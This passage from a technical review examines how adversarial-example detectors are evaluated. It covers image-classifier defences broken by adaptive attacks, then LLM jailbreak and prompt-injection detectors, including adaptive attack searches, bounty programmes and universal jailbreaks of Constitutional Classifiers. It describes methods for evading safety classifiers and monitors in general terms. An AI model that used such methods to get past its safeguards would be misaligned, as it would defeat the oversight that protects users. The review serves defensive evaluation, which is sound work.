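LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ/r_k)].

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. Adversarial examples from the usual attacks had higher LIDs than clean pictures. Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that lowered the LID along with the classifier's loss, and it never succeeded. Because the attack had no limit on the size of the change, this should have been a warning that the attack was faulty. Gradient descent handles LID badly because it follows the distances to the current nearest neighbours, and other pictures may become the nearest ones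 as the image changes.

Researchers re-tested the LID detector in 2018, using the trained detector supplied by its designers, Ma and colleagues. They made high-confidence adversarial examples to fool the classifier alone, changing no pixel value by more than 0.015 (about 4/255). The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the altered pictures, compared with 98% of clean ones. At least 95% of the altered pictures therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. Ma and colleagues told the researchers that they had not intended LID as a defence.

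### Attackers who did not know about the detector

Two of the ten detectors did well against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. One is Grosse and colleagues' digit classifier, which has an extra class for adversarial examples. The other is Gong and colleagues' separate network, which sorts pictures into clean and adversarial. Carlini and Wagner trained both on Carlini-Wagner examples from MNIST. Grosse and colleagues' classifier flagged 98.5% of new adversarial examples and correctly labeled half of the rest, so fewer than one in 100 both escaped detection and was misclassified. Gong and colleagues' network was right 98% of the time.

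An attacker who knew the parameters evaded both detectors every time. The average L2 distance rose from 2.05 for an unprotected classifier to 2.26 (10% more) for the extra class and 2.31 (13% more) for the separate network. To attack the separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged the detector and classifier into a single function with an extra class. This approach had failed on the dropout detector, but it worked here because it used the detector's raw score, which gives a usable gradient.

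Attackers could still evade both designs without knowing their parameters. Adversarial examples made on substitute models transferred 98% of the time, both to Gong and colleagues' network and to the classifier with the extra class.

Metzen and colleagues' detector also failed against an informed attacker. The merged-function attack fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the average distance between original and adversarial images on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227. People still could not tell the adversarial images from the originals.

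Xin Li and Fuxin Li also proposed blurring each picture before classifying it, by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. They called this "overly simplistic". It corrected 80% of low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, and an attacker who didn't know about the blur needed about three times the distortion to get high-confidence ones through. But the blur is equivalent to a convolutional layer, so an attacker can treat the blur and the classifier as one network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked this combined network, the average distortion they needed did not increase.

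### A dataset that made detection easy

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each picture as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the training pictures to those that vary least. On MNIST, adversarial examples contain much more of the last patterns than real digits do. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this difference with their own attack and then looked for its cause.

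The digits in MNIST are centered in a blank frame, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mainly of those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that slightly brightens the border therefore stands out, but only because of how the digits are laid out in MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows the detection rule can avoid changing the later components.

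Feinman and colleagues' density detector, which is separate from their dropout detector, also worked only on MNIST. It compares a picture with the training pictures of the class that the classifier assigned. If h(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, the score is the average of

exp(−|h(x) − h(s)|² / σ²)

over the training pictures s in that class, where σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. A low score means that the picture is unlike others with its label. The detector caught Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored higher than the pictures they came from, so they looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of their true one.

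To attack the MNIST version, Carlini and Wagner made an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until its density score matched that of a median training image. The attack worked at an average distance of 3.81. They think the detector did better on MNIST because it is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type that resists attack fairly well on that dataset.

Bhagoji and colleagues' defence also looked strong on MNIST, but mainly because the baseline classifier was weak. The defence keeps only a picture's first K principal components and classifies from those, so changes to the other components have no effect. It rejects nothing, though Carlini and Wagner counted it among their ten detectors. They trained 26 versions with K between 9 and 784. Fooling the version with 25 components took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the version with all 784. But these were all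 small fully connected networks, and almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool. When Carlini and Wagner put the same filter in front of a convolutional network, its robustness didn't improve.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Later designers knew that they had to consider attackers who target the detector, but their evaluations could still be far off. Bryniarski and colleagues chose four detectors from leading security and machine-learning conferences that nobody had yet broken:

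- Shan and colleagues plant "honeypots" in the classifier during training. These are small patterns that make a particular label easy to reach, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to find them. The detector flags pictures that activate the network in the same way as a honeypot.
- Sperl and colleagues train a second network on the activations of the classifier's dense layers.
- Tian and colleagues run a second classifier that first passes the picture through a wavelet transform, and flag pictures on which the two classifiers differ too much.
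- Liu and colleagues borrow a method for finding messages hidden in images, which examines the differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives success rates for an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

| Detector | Attack success in the original evaluation | Re-test at 5% FPR | Re-test at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | 2% | 100% | 93% |
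| Sperl and colleagues | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Tian and colleagues | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on every image for all four detectors at an FPR of 5%.

FGSM is a poor test of the honeypot detector because it takes a single large step along the gradient, which is exactly what honeypots exploit. An evaluator who used only FGSM would still have had a convincing result. The attack worked on the classifier, reducing its accuracy from 87% to 6%, and the detector had a near-perfect AUC of 0.994.

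Some original evaluations also used metrics that made problems harder to see. Tian and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.95 against the worst single attack, and Sperl and colleagues reported an accuracy of 73.9%. Neither figure measures how often an attacker gets a wrong label accepted at a threshold an operator would use.

Some of these results are more certain than others. Shan and colleagues, and Sperl and colleagues, each confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded their own detector. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt Liu and colleagues' detector with a small neural network as its final stage and the simpler of two sets of pixel statistics, so that result is stronger evidence against the pixel statistics than against the complete system. The new attacks also aren't the best possible. Against the honeypot detector at an FPR of 50%, the success rate fell from 93% to 92% when the budget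 tripled, which could not happen with an ideal attack.

Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector had a reported TPR of 99% at an FPR of 1%. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) broke it in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke it with a similar idea. Hosseini and colleagues compared three attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255. Each attack made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time.

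| Attack | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed only at the classifier | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Averaged over noisy copies | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| Imitating the scores of clean pictures | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The second attack is the one Roth and colleagues had suggested an informed attacker would use. At an FPR of 5% the detector still caught nearly half of the examples, and with ten times as much noise it caught 69%, even though it seems that a picture that keeps its wrong label under noise should pass a test based on noise.

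For the third attack, Hosseini and colleagues calculated the average raw scores of clean pictures in each class, once without noise (h) and once with it (h′). The attacker then minimises

α · ‖f(x) − h‖ + (1 − α) · ‖f(x + δ) − h′‖,

where f gives the classifier's raw scores, δ is random noise, α is 0.25, and h and h′ belong to the class the attacker wants. The noise-averaging attack only makes the wrong label stable. This one also makes its scores look normal, which is what the detector checks. About 97% of the attacks were joint successes at an FPR of 5%.

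### Retraining on the attack that worked

A designer may respond to a detector's failure by training it on the new adversarial examples. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with a small neural network that receives the raw scores of a picture and the average scores of its noisy copies. When trained on ordinary attacks, the network caught 1.6% of the imitation examples at an FPR of 5%. After training on imitation examples, it caught 62.7%. They then attacked the retrained detector by adding its loss to the attacker's objective, and its TPR fell to 1.7%.

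They also alternated attack and training for 25 rounds, making 1,000 new adversarial examples against the current detector in each round. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitation examples, but only 2.9% of those made to evade it. Testing it only on the kind of attack it had been trained on would have made it look mostly effective.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that no detector can reliably use raw scores to separate adversarial pictures from clean ones. Their experiments support a narrower claim because they used one small network and a modest number of examples. A larger detector with more training might do better, but its designer would still have to attack the final version.

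### Detectors that made attacks harder

Some of the ten detectors did force the attacker to change the picture more. The table gives the average L2 distances that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool both the classifier and the detector when they knew everything about both.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Blurring | No increase | Not reported |
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | 2.26 | Up less than 5% |
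| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | 2.31 | Up less than 5% |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | Not reported | 0.227 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | 3.81 | Ineffective even against an unaware attacker |

The increases for the density and dropout detectors on MNIST are substantial. Changes of this size start to become visible, so they would matter much more in an application where a person also looks at the picture than in one where only a machine sees it. The density detector's advantage disappears on CIFAR-10, so it is doubtful that this detector would help with ordinary photographs.

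On CIFAR-10, the distance of 1.1 for the dropout detector, spread evenly over a picture, changes each value by about 5 of the 255 levels, which is too little to see. The detector did increase the distance, though, and Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

The smaller gains are modest compared with those from adversarial training. The best classifier on RobustBench labels 87.28% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when an attacker may change them by an L2 distance of 0.5 and accepts any wrong label. Metzen and colleagues' detector fails at an average distance of 0.227, less than half of that, even though the attacker has to reach a chosen label. A defender who wants to make attacks harder would do better to start with a robust classifier.

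Sperl and colleagues' detector also retained some resistance in the later re-tests. With the budget of 0.01 and an FPR of 5%, the better of the two new attacks succeeded on 83% of images and the other on only 37%. The result therefore depended heavily on the attack used, and a third attack might have done better than both.

### Detector papers from 2026

Four papers from 2026 give an idea of current practice, though they are too few to represent the field and one team wrote two of them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network to check the classifier's label, and their *GraphRectify* transfers a detector from one classifier to another. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for adversarial examples in models that match images with text. It uses four measures of how unusual an input is, including density and LID, which had failed on image classifiers years earlier.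 *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) returns to testing a batch of inputs together.

| Paper | Attacker's knowledge in the adaptive test | Main metric | Threshold | What counts as evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Complete | AUC, TPR at 1% and 5% FPR, bypass rate | 5% FPR on clean images, set for each label | The detector accepts an image that already has the attacker's label |
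| *GraphRectify* | Complete | AUC | Fixed at 0.5, for accuracy only | No joint measure; classifier and detector results are separate |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Complete, except for the clean images used as a reference | AUC, FPR at 95% TPR | Set on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs | No joint measure in the main results |
| Zhou and colleagues | Aware of the detector | Share of adversarial batches flagged | Chosen false-alarm rate per batch | The whole batch passes |

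All four papers include attacks designed to evade the detector, which is the clearest improvement. Code is also easier to obtain. Three of the papers link to theirs, whereas most designers of the detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study would not share it. Reporting of joint success has improved less, and a reader can estimate it closely for only one of the four papers. Two of the papers also show signs of a weak adaptive attack.

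Vashagh and Razavi-Far have the most informative evaluation. They checked that every altered image stayed within the budget and reported how often the attack fooled the classifier (at least 96.4% of the time). On CIFAR-10 under PGD, their detector had an AUC of 79% and a bypass rate of 57%. The bypass rate counts only images that had already fooled the classifier, so the joint success rate is between 55% and 57%. They also attacked four older detectors, using a separate attack for each, which makes the comparison fairer than testing every detector on the same images. The bypass rates for the older detectors were between 98% and 100%.

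The paper's new idea is to use typical activation patterns, or "signatures", to create harder training examples, but in their further experiments the AUC on CIFAR-10 was higher without the signatures, at 83%. In a separate comparison, removing all training on attacks that target the detector reduced the AUC from 82% to 1%. That training teaches the second network to give attacked images their correct labels, which is a form of adversarial training. The detector therefore seems to work because it contains a fairly robust classifier, as one would expect from Tramèr's theorem.

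*GraphRectify* relies mainly on the AUC, and its results fail one of the sanity checks. The detector's average AUC was 0.912 under a 100-step attack but 0.836 under single-step FGSM, although the longer attack should have been at least as good at evading the detector. One possible cause is the longer attack's objective, which adds the classifier's loss to a term for evading the detector. The classifier's loss can grow without limit, while the evasion term stops improving once the detector classifies the image as clean with high confidence. The attack may therefore have used its budget to raise the loss on images that were already misclassified.

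FGSM may also have evaded the detector more often because it fooled the classifier less often. An image that the classifier still labels correctly can lower the detector's AUC without helping the attacker. The joint success rate for each attack at one threshold would distinguish between these explanations. The detector's accuracy at the fixed threshold was 70.8%, but its FPR can't be calculated from that figure alone.

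Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe their detector as robust to adaptive attacks, but many of their figures don't support this. When they measured the distance to an input's nearest neighbours, the AUC for one model on the Flickr30k photographs fell from 99.75% under an ordinary attack to 51.38% under an adaptive one, about the same as guessing. With LID, the AUC for another model fell from 99.37% to 31.56%. LID did better in other tests, and on a second set of photographs the AUC for one model was still 93%.

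In several cases, the adaptive attack made detection easier. For one model, the AUC of the LID detector rose from 74% under an ordinary attack to 90% under an adaptive one. An informed attacker could have used the ordinary attack, so the higher figure is weak evidence of robustness. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the adaptive tests compared each input with a smaller batch of clean images.

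Another weakness is that the paper reports the FPR at 95% TPR for ordinary attacks. Finding the threshold that gives 95% TPR requires the scores of the adversarial inputs, which an operator doesn't have and an attacker can change.

Zhou and colleagues' detector is designed to control false alarms. It compares a batch of inputs with a pool of clean ones and, like Grosse and colleagues' test, reshuffles the two to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. They found that an MMD test on the classifier's internal features flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. Their own test, which measures how spread out the features are and how they respond to random noise, flagged almost every batch of ten at a budget of 4/255. They report that it also withstood an adaptive attack.

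These rates apply to batches of ten images, so they aren't directly comparable to the TPR of a detector that judges single images. An alarm doesn't identify which images in the batch are adversarial, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the inputs can also trigger an alarm. They tested batches with 20% to 100% adversarial images. An attacker who needs only one success could send a single adversarial image among ordinary traffic, making up 10% of a batch, which is below the tested range.

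## Applying the same rules to detectors of attacks on language models

Many detectors now screen text instead of pictures, to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get output the model is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping the model will read them and follow them instead of the user's. The detector may examine the incoming text, the model's answer, or the model's internal activity.

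### Success without a distance limit

A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any particular harmless prompt, so there is no agreed perturbation budget. That rules out Tramèr's check on implausible claims, which halves the budget. An evaluator also has to plot the success rate against the attacker's effort, measured in queries, hours or money, instead of against ε.

Automated attacks are also less dependable on text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can a pixel. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes gradient attacks on text as still unreliable. People who write prompts by hand often do better than programs, which was never true of adversarial images.

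Joint success requires the exchange to get past every detector and the model to give the harmful answer or take the harmful action. An attack that gets past the detectors can still fail, because the model may refuse by itself or answer badly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two jailbreaks that disguise the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other.

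The evaluator therefore has to say how good an answer must be to count as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that Anthropic trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. In the paper's tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half of the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. By that standard, nine of the 113 attacks that testers submitted drew harmful answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions. When only fully detailed answers counted, no attack succeeded on more than five questions.

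### Flagged prompts and prevented harm

The share of attack prompts that a detector flags can differ greatly from the share of harm it prevents. Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of their testers' prompts on several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with safety training to about 14%. Adding the classifier that reads prompts cut the rate to 2%, and adding the one that reads answers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is probably so low because testers had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for anything harmful.

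Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 such prompts on the model with safety training, and 140 produce a harmful answer. A detector that flagged only the other 860 would have a TPR of 86% but prevent no harm, while one that flagged only the 140 would have a TPR of 14% and prevent all of it. Real detectors fall between these extremes, and the TPR alone doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

Direct measurements of harm can be unreliable because evaluators usually have another language model judge the answers. *Beyond AUROC* checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them. It therefore reports only how many attack prompts each detector flags. Automated attackers can also learn to satisfy the judge's criteria without achieving the attack's goal, so *The Attacker Moves Second* verified every successful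 attack by hand.

The evaluator should test the whole system as users will use it, because other parts can fail even when the classifier works. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Thresholds on real traffic

*Beyond AUROC* examines four detectors that read a model's internal activity, on four fairly small open models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacker uses published jailbreaks from twelve families without changing them, so this is a zero-knowledge test.

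One of the detectors, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new one and computes

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · Σ mⱼ,

where mⱼ is the number of malicious prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest benign one. This is the average rank of the k nearest benign prompts. If k is 3 and those prompts rank first, third and seventh, the mⱼ are 0, 1 and 4, and r is 2 + 5/3 = 3.67. MTK then flags a prompt if its ranks across the layers form an unusual pattern.

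The researchers first set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Chance variation in a sample of 200 would explain rates only up to about 9%. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model (counting a simple baseline detector).

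A larger calibration set would not have fixed this. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of real prompts, its false positive rate was lower than when they calibrated it on Dolly prompts. MTK's benign references also include Dolly prompts, which helps explain why other Dolly prompts get unusually low scores and therefore set the threshold too low.

Much of the detectors' apparent strength came from those extra false alarms. With the Dolly threshold, a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activity caught an average of 88.0% of attacks on Llama-3 and 76.5% on Vicuna. With a threshold set on real prompts, it caught 68.3% and 40.3%.

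The results behind these averages also differ greatly between attacks. The next table gives some of MTK's results with a threshold set for a 5% FPR on real prompts. The suffix attack adds a computer-generated string to the request.

| Model | Attack family | AUC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Suffix | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 | Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | Evolved templates | 0.925 | 10.8% |
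| Mistral | Split requests | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Llama-3 | Translation into Zulu | 0.975 | 75.2% |
| Mistral | Suffix | 0.981 | 100% |

In the first four rows, a high AUC again goes with a low TPR. On Llama-2, MTK's TPR against the suffix attack rises from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in the threshold in this range can make the detector miss most of these attacks instead of catching nearly all of them.

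To check that the result didn't depend on one request, the researchers attached suffixes to 850 harmful requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of the resulting prompts, compared with 96.9% of the same requests without suffixes. The researchers did not re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests, so some of the prompts that MTK missed may not have worked as jailbreaks.

At an FPR of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average over the twelve families. The table compares the detectors on Llama-2. The last row is the baseline, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, without using Llama-2's internal activity.

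| Detector | Mean AUC | Mean TPR at 5% FPR | Mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Linear classifier | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Unpredictable text | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The baseline's AUC is not much better than guessing, but at an FPR of 1% it catches more attacks than MTK. It flags every suffix prompt on three of the four models because random-looking strings are easy to spot, but it misses most attacks written in fluent language. An operator could reasonably run it alongside one of the other detectors.

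Changing the reference prompts can shift which attacks a detector catches. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious references with prompts built like the suffix attack, its TPR for that attack on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average TPR for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR for the suffix attack from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same references with ordinary malicious prompts had little effect on Llama-3 and a much smaller effect on Mistral than the suffix-style prompts had.

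The choice of references also affects how far a reader can trust a single published result. MTK's designers released it with one random seed for each model, and the seed determines the reference prompts, among other things. Out of about 50 seeds, the released one gave the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Seeds chosen without regard to their results would very rarely rank this high, though *Beyond AUROC* draws no conclusion about how the designers chose them.

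### Attacks that respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* tests twelve defences against attackers who adapt to them. Its researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four of the defences are detectors that classify text, and two others check for signs that an input has changed the model's behaviour. The remaining six rely on special prompts or extra training.

Most of the detectors were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model handles email, travel bookings and office messages while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack succeeds only if this model carries out the attacker's task, so the result is a joint success rate. The fixed attack in the table is a template that comes with the benchmark. In the adaptive attack, another language model proposes wordings and revises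 them based on the system's responses, including the detector's score, for up to 800 queries.

| Detector | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard also resists the adaptive attack best, but the model completes only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place. The detectors ran at different FPRs, so the table can't show which is best. PIGuard might lose much of its advantage at a threshold an operator could tolerate.

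MELON runs the model a second time with a substitute request and checks whether the model takes the same actions. MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing about this second run. With Llama-3.3 as the protected model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it, so secrecy would have helped only a little.

The other defences did no better. Two that add to the prompt or mark parts of it let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. For a model with extra training against injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The original evaluation of Data Sentinel, the other behavioural detector, found almost no missed attacks. It used the right criterion, since an attack had to pass the detector and make the model perform a different task. The new attack did both, and the model performed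 the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

People were the strongest attackers. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, without being told which defences were in place. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario while the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

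The competition also shows why the share of successful attempts is a poor measure of a defence. For one model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much they had practised. A more informative measure is whether anyone succeeded and how much effort it took.

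### How a laboratory tests deployed classifiers

Sharma and colleagues first tested their classifiers by inviting 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them were active. They told the testers how the system was built, offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. In an estimated 4,720 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no operator could have used it at that threshold.

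A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Its rules were different and covered only chemical weapons, and its designers tested it on computer-generated attacks, of which it blocked over 95%. The thousands of hours of testing were done on the earlier version, so neither version was shown to achieve both results.

People soon found attacks that the automated test had not. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system held out for five days, then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The four shared $55,000. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automated grader told them whether each answer was good enough, which a real attacker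 would have to find out by following the instructions. But they had only a week.

Cunningham and colleagues report similar tests of four designs. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused |
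|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers found one such vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in the last design during an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to be sure. If it were as vulnerable as the first design, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed between the tests.

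A bounty programme can also miss attacks that better-equipped attackers find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, then produced universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers automatically, using only feedback on whether the system flagged each attempt. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

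The refusal rates come from real traffic, which is much better than using curated prompts. They include refusals of real attacks, but are close to the FPR if attacks are rare. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38 percentage points, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of that difference doesn't come from the new design. They had set the thresholds of the first two designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts. Both refused less than that on production traffic, so the refusal rate at a fixed threshold can shift in either direction when the traffic changes.

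An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate of false alarms for a few users. If 1% of queries were about biology and all the refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused one biology question in 20. Such false alarms led Anthropic to loosen the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. An evaluator should therefore report the FPR separately for the fields closest to the forbidden topics.

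Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's cybersecurity classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin, so an attacker who gets past these classifiers may have gained nothing dangerous. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the safeguards, but several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic proposes to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

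It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. That figure covers only one known technique. Hosseini and colleagues' retrained image detector did well on the attack it was trained on but failed against the next one, so the new classifier also needs to be tested on new attacks.

In Carlini and Wagner's terms, most of the human tests gave the attacker limited knowledge, with the ability to make queries as well:

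| Test | What the attacker had | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond AUROC* | Published prompts | Zero knowledge |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated search | Queries, detector's score and decision | Limited knowledge |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, competition | Queries and the model's visible actions | Zero knowledge at first, with feedback |
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | Queries, the system's design, some grading | Limited knowledge |
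| Sharma and colleagues, later version | Attacks fixed in advance, some aimed at classifiers | Mostly zero knowledge |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | Queries, a published description, a grader | Limited knowledge |
| Cunningham and colleagues, bounty | Queries, sample questions and grading criteria | Limited knowledge |

None of these attackers had the classifiers' weights. That is realistic for a hosted service, but the results provide little evidence about what would happen if the weights leaked.

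### Are known attacks a fair test?

The case for testing with known attacks is stronger for language models than for images, because anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website and paste it into a chat window without programming or access to the model's internals. Even *The Attacker Moves Second* accepts that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers. Known attacks can also expose a bad detector, as they did with MTK.

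But known attacks stop working over time. On GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's fixed template never succeeded even without a detector, so it couldn't show whether adding one helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time both without a detector and with PromptGuard. Testing PromptGuard on that model with the template alone would have given it a perfect score, even though it made no measurable difference against the adaptive search.

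The ease of copying is also a reason not to rely on old attacks, because thousands of people can use a new universal jailbreak the day someone publishes it. How well a detector copes with ordinary users then depends on how hard it was for the first person to get past it, which only an adaptive test can measure. Neither study measured how much hostile traffic consists of copied prompts, but a high share would make adaptive testing more important.

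An operator can limit the damage from a new jailbreak by retraining the detector, or by blocking accounts that repeatedly set the detector off. Anthropic did neither during its demonstration, so that participants could attack a fixed system. An operator that does both can tolerate some successful attacks, as long as it notices them quickly. An evaluator of such a service should measure how long a new jailbreak keeps working after its first use, as well as how many old ones the detector catches.
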